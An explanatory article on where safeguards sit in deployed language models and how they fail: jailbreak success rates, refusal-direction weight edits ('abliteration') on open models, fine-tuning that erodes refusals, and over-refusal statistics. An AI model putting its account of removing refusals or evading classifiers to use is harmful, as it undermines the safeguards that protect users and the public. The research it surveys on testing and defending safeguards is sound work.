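# How weight edits and configuration settings alter safeguards in deployed language models

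## Where the safeguards of a deployed model sit

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies deploy these models in chatbots, coding tools and customer-service systems, and some users ask them for help with malware, fraud or weapons. A safeguard is anything that keeps a deployed model from giving that help. Some safeguards are built into the model by training. Others are separate programs, written instructions or account rules that a company adds around the model. When the model declines a request, its response is called a refusal. Refusals look much the same to the user whichever safeguard produced them, but that safeguard determines how they are affected when somebody edits the model, rewrites its instructions, changes a setting or switches off a filter.

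Where the safeguards sit also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model.

### Weights, tokens and safety training

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights, often many billions of learned numbers, determine how it turns those tokens into output. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights at one point in the model's history. Developers save many checkpoints, and two that the public knows as one model can behave differently.

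A model first learns to predict text, which gives it no particular reason to refuse requests. Developers add safety training afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of response they rated highly. Developers also write attacks on their own models and train the models to refuse them. Both methods are limited by the examples they use. Raters are inconsistent, and nobody can specify the desired behaviour precisely enough to cover every use.

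Training makes the opening words of a refusal very probable when the preceding text resembles the harmful requests in the training examples. It does not add a rule or a line of code that checks whether a request is harmful and blocks it. If the probability of a refusal is 98% for some request, about 20 of every 1,000 identical requests will get an answer, and a change of wording can raise or lower that probability.

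Attackers exploit this by trying again. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten attempts still got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. If the attempts were independent, which isn't quite true, each would have only about a 7% chance of success. Newer models resist better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The gap somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had the prompts designed to defeat earlier models.

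### One request through a hosted model

When someone asks a hosted chatbot for a program that steals saved passwords, the provider knows which account sent the request before any model reads it. The safeguards that apply can depend on the account, under rules that only the provider can change. Anthropic offers one of its Claude models under two names, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI applies a stricter standard to accounts that it rates as higher risk.

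The next safeguard is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's messages. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on someone else's hosted model. Anthropic writes the system prompt for its own app, claude.ai, while a bank that builds an assistant on Claude writes its own. The model receives these instructions as more tokens, so their effect also depends on training, but they can be changed quickly. When tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed worse responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm, and weaknesses in child safety, Anthropic addressed most of the problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt and left fixes to the model itself for later releases. An operator who uses the same model through the API writes a separate system prompt, and presumably does not get that update automatically.

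The request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate model or probe that screens requests or responses and can block them. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower, specially trained model identifies the content's risk category and blocks the most serious content. Classifiers can also steer a reply instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, it can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. The provider trains and tunes the classifiers, though operators may adjust some filters on some services.

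If the password request passes the earlier checks, it reaches the model, which has a trained tendency to refuse. The provider controls the weights, and a customer can alter them only where the provider sells fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. The account check can also affect how the model refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which OpenAI switches on for higher-risk accounts.

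Sampling settings such as temperature control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, and whoever calls the API can often change them. Nobody designed sampling as a safeguard, but it determines whether a model with a 98% chance of refusing a request refuses or answers it.

A last set of classifiers checks the reply as the model generates it. OpenAI's classifiers for higher-risk cases read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check examines the content, then either blocks it or lets it continue. Claude's classifiers can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, advises discarding the partial reply and shows how to send the request to another Claude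 model. The request may later count against the account, and repeated attempts can lead to a review, tighter blocking or a ban.

Real systems don't follow this sequence exactly. OpenAI, for example, runs the same two-tier monitor over both prompts and replies. Developers stack the steps because each one sometimes fails, and a request that gets past one may be stopped by the next. Engineers call this defence in depth. Stacking can also hide the failure of a single safeguard, as SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, found in the autumn of 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of one checkpoint under different safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused under the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied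 an updated variant that refused every such request. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would have seen no difference between the early variant, which had largely lost its trained refusal, and the updated one.

### The same request on a private computer

Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks it for the password stealer on a machine at home. There is no account for a provider to check or close. The person chooses the sampling settings and can write any system prompt or leave it blank. No classifier reads the request or the reply unless the person installs one. Only the trained tendency to refuse remains, and it is stored in a file that the person can alter. Bengio and colleagues write that people can use and modify such models without oversight or control by the original developer.

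Developers can also build in a safeguard that stays with the model file by leaving harmful material out of the text from which the model first learns. If the model then fails to refuse a harmful request, it has less harmful knowledge to reveal. Bengio and colleagues find some evidence that this filtering holds up better in open-weight models than later training does. It seems to work better against complicated harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text, and developers can't be sure of catching all the harmful material in such large datasets.

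A model with open weights can still have the other layers of safeguards. A company can run a downloaded model on its own servers and add accounts, a system prompt and classifiers, giving its customers something much like a hosted model. But those layers apply only to people who use the company's service, and anyone else who downloads the model gets only the weights.

### Measuring refusal

To measure how much a change has affected refusal, researchers send a model two sets of test requests, one harmful and the other harmless but chosen to resemble harmful requests, such as a crime novelist's question about how a poison works. A person can classify the replies, but another model usually does it because there are so many. Anthropic, for example, has its models grade Claude's responses, with human review as a check. The share of harmful requests that the model answers is the harmful compliance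 rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

Either number alone misleads. The figures in this table are invented:

| System | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |
| Model A | 3 | 40 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 |
| Model C | 25 | 1 |

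The useless system scores best on harmful compliance, where A and B tie. C scores best on over-refusal, even though it answers a quarter of the harmful requests. Both measures are needed to separate A, which refuses two in five harmless requests that merely sound alarming, from B, which can mostly distinguish such requests from harmful ones.

Real results show the same tension between refusing harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. According to OpenAI, SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Anthropic saw a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless requests. The trade-off is common but not inevitable.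 OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures in its broader tests, which were built from difficult conversations with real users.

Such percentages depend heavily on what the tester counted, and just as much on which layers were running. SecureBio's test counts a reply as a refusal if a classifier blocks it or if a jury of models finds that it does not really answer the question; a stricter definition would give a lower figure. OpenAI measured the 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreaks with its production classifiers off, so that figure measures the trained tendency, whereas the 82.9% measures a whole system. OpenAI also deliberately picks hard cases, so error rates on its tests are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary traffic.

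Fallback to a second model also makes refusals harder to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers can pass a blocked request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's answers as part of Fable's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included them and one that treated every refusal as a failure. These were tests of ability, but the same choice arises in any test of refusal, because a request that one model declines and another answers could be counted as either refused or answered.

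### Reversibility and auditability

Assessing a change to a model's safeguards requires knowing how reversible it is as well as how much it changes refusal behavior. Reversibility concerns who can undo the change, how fast, and in which copies. The provider of a hosted model can usually act for all users at once. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back into service with a new classifier that blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Users did not have to install anything. Someone who has altered a copy of an open-weight model can restore it in an afternoon by downloading the original again. The developer can publish a better checkpoint but cannot replace the copies that other people already hold.

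A change is auditable if someone other than the person who made it can find out that it happened and what it did. This depends on what trace the change leaves and who can see it. When a Claude classifier declines a request, the developer who sent it gets a notice that usually names the policy area, and if a second model answers, the response names that model. But Anthropic does not publish the full routing for each model, so developers learn about it one response at a time.

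Anthropic at first hid some safeguards from users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's apology, which called this "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards are harder to work around, so they can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic therefore warned that making them visible would mean more false alarms for a while. While the safeguards were hidden, Anthropic could see what it was doing but outsiders could not, just as nobody without SecureBio's special access could have noticed the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

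If the maker of a modified open-weight model publishes the file, anyone can examine it. If the maker keeps it private, nobody else can. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for working out whether one model descends from another, as well as watermarks that developers can embed in the weights. Examination works best with an attested reference, which is an original checkpoint whose identity its publisher vouches for, for example with a signed hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one, so a mismatch proves that a copy is not the original. The mismatch does not show whether somebody removed the refusals or only compressed the weights to fit a smaller machine. Someone has to run both sets of test requests again to find out.

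## Removing refusal by editing published weights

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can weaken its trained refusals without further training. The usual method is a refusal-direction edit, which changes the weights so that the model can't express an internal pattern tied to refusal. Hobbyists call this abliteration, and they have used it to make many of the available "uncensored" models. The technique grew out of 2024 research into how refusal works inside a model. Researchers have since found that the explanation is much more complicated, and they have begun to measure what else the edit changes.

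### One direction in thirteen models

A model's activations represent each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A pattern across those numbers often tracks a concept, such as the language of the text or whether its mood is positive. Researchers call the pattern a direction because the list can be treated as a point in space, and adding more of the pattern moves the point one particular way. Suppressing a direction erases the point's coordinate along it and leaves the others. Similarly, if a navigator erases every latitude from a record of ships' positions, the longitudes remain, but the record no longer shows which ships lie to the north.

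Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. In each they found a single direction on which refusal largely depended. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer when the direction was suppressed, and models refused harmless requests when it was added. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction arguably gave stronger evidence than suppressing it, because suppression might have reduced refusals by damaging the model generally, while such damage would not explain why a model refused harmless requests.

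The researchers could suppress the direction while the model ran, or alter the weights so that the model never produced it. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, so one set of test results applies to both. But people can save and share the altered weights as an ordinary model file.

On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised Qwen 7B's compliance rate from 7% to 79% and Qwen 72B's from 8.5% to 78%. Llama 2's compliance rose much less with its standard system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The smallest version went from 0% to 22.6% and the largest from 0% to 4.4%. Without the system prompt, the same edited models answered 79.9% and 62.9% of the requests. The prompt therefore still prevented many harmful answers from Llama 2 after the edit had removed most of its trained refusal, but people who run the model on their own computers can choose whether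 to keep the prompt.

The edit left general ability almost intact. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the edit. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The same model dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

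Arditi and colleagues also considered whether publishing the method would do harm. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, but the new method was simpler and cheaper, with computing costs under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers judged that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, though they expected the risk from misuse to grow as models became more capable. They also cautioned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does when someone suppresses or adds it, and that it might represent something like harm or danger.

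### More than one direction

A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) made the first serious challenge to the single-direction account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as "concept cones", bundles of directions any of which can control refusal. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had cones with more dimensions.

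In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others involved harmless requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person with a body. One category consisted of over-refusals. For each category, they identified a direction in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs in Gemma 2 scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0. Repeated estimates for a single category agreed at above 0.95, so noise does not explain the differences.

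Joad and colleagues found that adding different directions mostly had the same effect, which was to make models refuse more prompts of every kind. They used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Adding almost any of the directions raised both refusal rates towards 100%. In Gemma 2, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones. Qwen, however, barely reacted to the direction for incomplete requests. The wording of the refusals did vary. When a question concerned stealing from an old woman, some directions produced replies that a text program cannot steal anything, and others produced replies that stealing is wrong.

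Removing directions gave less consistent results. Without the safety direction, the models' safety refusals and over-refusals fell towards zero, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. On a different pool of prompts, removing one category's direction usually overturned less than a quarter of refusals, while removing a component shared by all categories overturned 70% to 87%. An edit can therefore look nearly complete on one test and weak on another, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how much refusal an edited model has lost.

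Joad and colleagues explain the pattern by breaking the activations down into smaller features. A core set of features appears across many kinds of refusal, and many less common ones are specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. If they are right, the direction found in 2024 does control refusal, but more features are involved than the early experiments showed. It is not known whether the same holds for models ten times the size, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about them.

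Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared safety refusals with replies in which a model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Across six models and 213 sets of matched prompts, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Adding the directions mostly increased refusals, but the researchers did not test removing them. It seems plausible that an edit aimed at safety refusals would also make a model somewhat less likely to admit ignorance, and so more likely to invent an answer. Some refusals survived in the experiments by Joad and colleagues, which suggests that this effect would be partial.

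*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports the same refusal representation in Falcon-Mamba, which does not use the transformer architecture behind most chatbots.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

A model that no longer refuses a request may still represent it internally as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness distinct from the one for refusal. Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so to tell them apart, they appended a question to harmless instructions asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if it now judged the instruction harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

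A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it, so the refusal direction may not control refusing at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name is mainly functional. They suggested that the direction may be shallower than a decision to decline, and may mostly bring out the words that models have learned to refuse with. This is a concession, but it is consistent with the rest of their evidence.

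An edit can remove a model's refusal but leave its recognition of harm intact because the model computes the two in different places. In the multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm becomes detectable in the middle of the network, in nearly the same form for every language tested, while refusal forms much later. The directions for harm and refusal are almost unrelated, with a similarity of at most 0.10.

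Models also seem to acquire moral knowledge and refusal at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked both through the published training checkpoints of OLMo-3. The model's representation of moral content formed while it was first learning to predict text, and later training shifted that representation once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction had only a faint precursor at that early stage and formed mostly during later training. Removing this direction cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to zero but left its accuracy at judging right and wrong about the same (0.73 against 0.75).

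Refusal and moral judgment were harder to separate in Llama 3.1. Removing refusal lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while random edits left it at about 0.75. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the drop to Llama's refusals drawing on a broader range of moral content. The samples are small, and OLMo-3 rarely refused even before the edit, so it is hard to say which of these models is typical.

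Fine-tuning also seems to leave the recognition of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal assessment of harm barely changed. They used that assessment to build a detector, which on Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, caught 17.8%. A company hosting a model with weakened refusals could use such a detector, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to install one. *HARC* (2026) proposes instead that developers train the harm and refusal directions to work together.

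### Side effects on unrelated decisions

Standard benchmarks mostly measure ability, so they could miss a change in a model's inclinations. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such a change by comparing how the original and edited versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predicted share prices. For each of 18 weeks, every version read the same analysts' briefs and debate about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. It then predicted whether each share would rise or fall, stated its confidence, and wrote one sentence criticizing its own decision. Each version made every decision five times, for 21,600 decisions in all.

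Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a stable difference between two versions of a model reflects a leaning rather than skill. The task was also unrelated to refusal, and the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions.

| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Length of self-criticism | up 4.0 words | up 7.4 words |
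| Uncertainty words, per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |

The rising market does not explain the edited models' optimism. Both versions of each model read identical evidence, and the gap between them persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Both edited models used fewer words of doubt and more concessions such as "although". Confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models, though Gemma's change was tiny. This counts against the idea that an edited model simply speaks more freely. The edited models were nearly as consistent across repeated runs as the originals, and they nearly always followed the required format. The clearest loss of quality was in Gemma, which named a concrete price or level that would change its answer in 85% of cases, down from 95% before the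 edit.

Only the optimism result confirms a prediction that Fafuła registered in advance. A prediction about very low confidence failed because almost no model reported confidence that low. Fafuła drew up the list of uncertainty words after the run, so the finding based on it is exploratory.

A larger limitation is that the same person made both edited models, by a process that is not fully public. The shifts might come from removing refusal itself or from some detail of that person's method, and finding out would require models edited by someone else. Fafuła also used only one task, in Polish, with the model playing a single role. Still, a lean of 12 points is a lot for a company that lets an edited model make decisions, though someone who only wants a chatbot that answers more questions might never notice it.

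Fafuła nearly published a different result, because a pilot study comparing two versions compressed with different tools suggested that the edit removed doubt. The main finding did not hold with uncompressed models. Fafuła then found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template, which garbled its instructions. A template is the file that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. Anyone comparing a modified model with its original has to check every file in the download, because a difference in behaviour may not come from the edit.

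### Partial edits and other legitimate uses

Many people who edit refusals want a model that stops declining harmless requests. Llama 2 is notorious for such refusals. Its 7-billion-weight version, for example, refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove only this kind of refusal.

When Wang and colleagues removed the whole direction associated with over-refusals, the same model's harmful compliance rate rose from 2.3% to 46.1%, because over-refusals and proper refusals share much of the same pattern. They therefore removed only the part of that direction not shared with proper refusals. The table gives the results under a stricter method of scoring harmful answers. The harmless requests come from a test designed to provoke over-refusal, so the starting figures for them are far worse than ordinary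 use would produce.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% to 2.3% | 60.9% to 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.1% to 6.1% | 27.3% to 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6% to 5.4% | 14.8% to 65.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6% to 2.3% | 5.5% to 26.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3% to 0.8% | 4.7% to 30.5% |

This is a good trade-off for most of the models. Llama 2 7B answered more than four times as many harmless requests, while its rate of compliance with harmful requests more than tripled from a low base. The test included only 128 harmful requests, so that increase amounts to about five extra answers and its exact size is uncertain. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. By comparison, a system prompt emphasizing safety cut Llama 3's compliance with harmful requests from 3.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut the share of harmless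 requests answered from 27.3% to 0.7%.

The strength of the edit is adjustable. At the most cautious setting, the edited Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At an intermediate setting it offered to help but advised against the practice, and at a looser one it gave plain instructions. Looser settings also increased harmful compliance, quickly in three of the models and much more slowly in Llama 2 13B, where the two kinds of refusal were better separated from the start. The right setting depends on the purpose, so a cookery app and a service for children could reasonably choose different ones.

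Edits can also strengthen refusal. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes a weight edit that raised a safety score for Llama 2 7B from 49.9% to 88.1%, but also raised over-refusal on difficult harmless prompts from 60.1% to 66.4%. Changing the activations at run time instead gave a safety score of only 80.1% and over-refusal of 76%.

Run-time changes have the advantage that an operator can apply them selectively. In *OPIUM* (2026), adding the refusal direction to a Qwen2.5 model cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests that it answered in full fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. A corrected version raised that share to 61.3% but lost most of the safety gain, with harmful compliance at 27.5%. *EmoRSS* (2026) describes a narrower intervention, which counteracts emotional wording that can make models refuse harmless requests. It lowered such refusals by 4.17 percentage points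 in Qwen3-8B and 0.52 in Llama 3.1 8B, with no increase in harmful answers.

Some people have good reasons to remove refusal almost entirely. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help to make a weapon learns little from a refusal, because the model may refuse whether or not it could help. An edited copy lets the tester find out with little effort. Researchers also need such copies to study how refusal works and what its removal damages, and most of the work described here used them for this purpose. However, the evidence on side effects suggests that test results from an edited copy need careful interpretation. If refusals survive in some categories, or if the edit has altered the model's judgment, the copy may misrepresent what the original could do without its safeguards.

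### Undoing an edit

To undo an edit, a user needs the original file, either kept or downloaded again. The edit deletes part of what the weights contained, and nobody can reconstruct that part exactly from the edited file. Further training might teach the edited copy to refuse again, but these would be new refusals that need testing.

Undoing an edit means restoring the weights, configuration files and template together. If Fafuła had replaced only the weights of the edited Gemma, the outdated template would still have garbled the instructions. Fafuła hashed every weight file, configuration file and template in all four models and compared each edited version with its original. Users can check a restored copy against an attested reference in the same way if they know which original it came from, but someone who received an edited model second-hand may not know this.

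Suppressing the refusal direction at run time is easier to reverse than editing the weights, because switching off the intervention immediately restores the model. The weights never change, so their hash still matches the original even if the running model no longer refuses.

The publisher has much less power than the user to restore refusals, because it cannot change the copies on other people's machines. Withdrawing the original weights would leave those copies working and make the originals harder to obtain for anyone who wanted to go back to them. A hosting site can take down an edited model, but this does not affect copies already downloaded. Each person who holds a copy of the edited weights decides whether to restore the refusals, and those who removed them deliberately are the least likely to do so.

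## Fine-tuning through OpenAI's hosted service

A refusal-direction edit requires the model's file, which customers of a hosted model never receive. Some can still change the model's weights by supplying examples on which the provider trains a private version. OpenAI launched such a service in August 2023. By 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

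OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps. A customer prepares at least ten examples, each pairing a request with the reply the model should give, then uploads the file and picks a base model. OpenAI trains the model on its own servers, which takes minutes or hours, and gives the new version a private name. The customer uses that name in API requests instead of the base model's. OpenAI keeps the weights of both versions, and the model other customers use does not change.

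Training adjusts the model's weights to make the replies in the customer's examples more probable. The standard training objective measures only how well the model matches those examples. It has no term for refusing harmful requests, so refusals can weaken without penalty.

### The 2023 experiments

Two months after the launch, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how easily this happens in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B on their own machines. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table counts only replies that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

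| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The results for harmless data matter more to most customers, who do not want to remove refusals and have no reason to suspect that they have. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor and assumes the original safety training will still work. Harmless data weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more consistently than refusals in other categories, so a quick check on a few subjects could miss the damage.

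Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the training data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples reduced harmful compliance in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals reduced it only from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. No mixture restored the original model's safety.

### Harmless data and newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger losses from very small amounts of harmless data. They tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had built. As released, the models answered 6.2% and 7.3% of these requests. Guo and colleagues also made versions with extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which answered none.

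When training could change all the weights, every version answered between about 60% and 86% of the harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples. They answered far fewer with LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the harmful compliance rates for training on Alpaca.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
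|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning did not guarantee robustness. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples scored 0% before fine-tuning but did worse than the ordinary version afterward.

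The most alarming column probably overstates the danger to a commercial customer, because the same training also damaged the models. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A customer would surely notice that and discard the model. LoRA with 5,000 examples is more worrying because it raised Llama's harmful compliance from 6.2% to 44.8% but left its MMLU score at 65.3%, so little in ordinary use would reveal the change.

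OpenAI tells customers only that it uses their examples to update the model's weights, so it is hard to say which of these results applies better to its service. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether models much larger than theirs are as fragile. The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, remain the most direct evidence of how fine-tuning on harmless data affects a hosted model.

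The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 1,000 harmless examples picked at random from Alpaca. Harmful compliance fell from 7.9% to 5.2% on the requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled, but rose from 11.0% to 26.3% on another set of harmful requests. A customer who ran only the first test would have concluded that the training was safe. Incidental details such as the random seed may also change the results, which is why *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. Small differences between published figures therefore mean little, although a rise from 6% to 45% is too large to dismiss as noise.

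### More compliance, with recognition of harm intact

The models that Zhao and colleagues retrained to accept harmful instructions still distinguished them from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same holds for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on harmless data. They identified one direction in the activations that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model complied. Fine-tuning barely changed the activations along the harm direction but shifted them considerably towards compliance. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups in the activations. The training had made the model more compliant with requests in general, including harmful ones.

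Guo and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method. In their fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusal still grew as the model processed a harmful request, but the signal for compliance grew more and outweighed it. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because hardly any computation follows the final layer and copying its activations comes close to replacing the answer itself.

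Their repair experiments are better evidence that the models could still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without retraining, making each reply begin with a fixed apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. A fixed apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the models must have kept that knowledge through fine-tuning.

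Fine-tuning may also weaken a model's safeguards late and suddenly. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B throughout training on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights drifted steadily towards where training on harmful data would have taken them. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. If hosted models behave like Qwen3, a model that does well on safety tests after one round of training could lose most of its refusals in the next.

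### Preserving refusals, and the cost

If general compliance is the problem, a provider could remove the examples that increase it most. Zhang and colleagues built a filter to do this and used it to drop the riskiest fifth of 10,000 harmless examples. After fine-tuning on the filtered Alpaca data, Llama 3.1 complied with 32.5% of the harder set of harmful requests, compared with 61.8% without the filter and 11.0% before any fine-tuning. With Dolly, it complied with 47.0%, compared with 80.5% without the filter. The filter prevented much of the increase, but the fine-tuned models still answered three or four times as many harmful requests as the original. Zhang and colleagues report only safety results, and a customer would also want to know how well the model did its job without the removed examples.

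The examples their method rated safest came mostly from narrow tasks, such as classification and extracting facts from a text. This is mildly reassuring, since OpenAI recommends fine-tuning for classification, among other uses.

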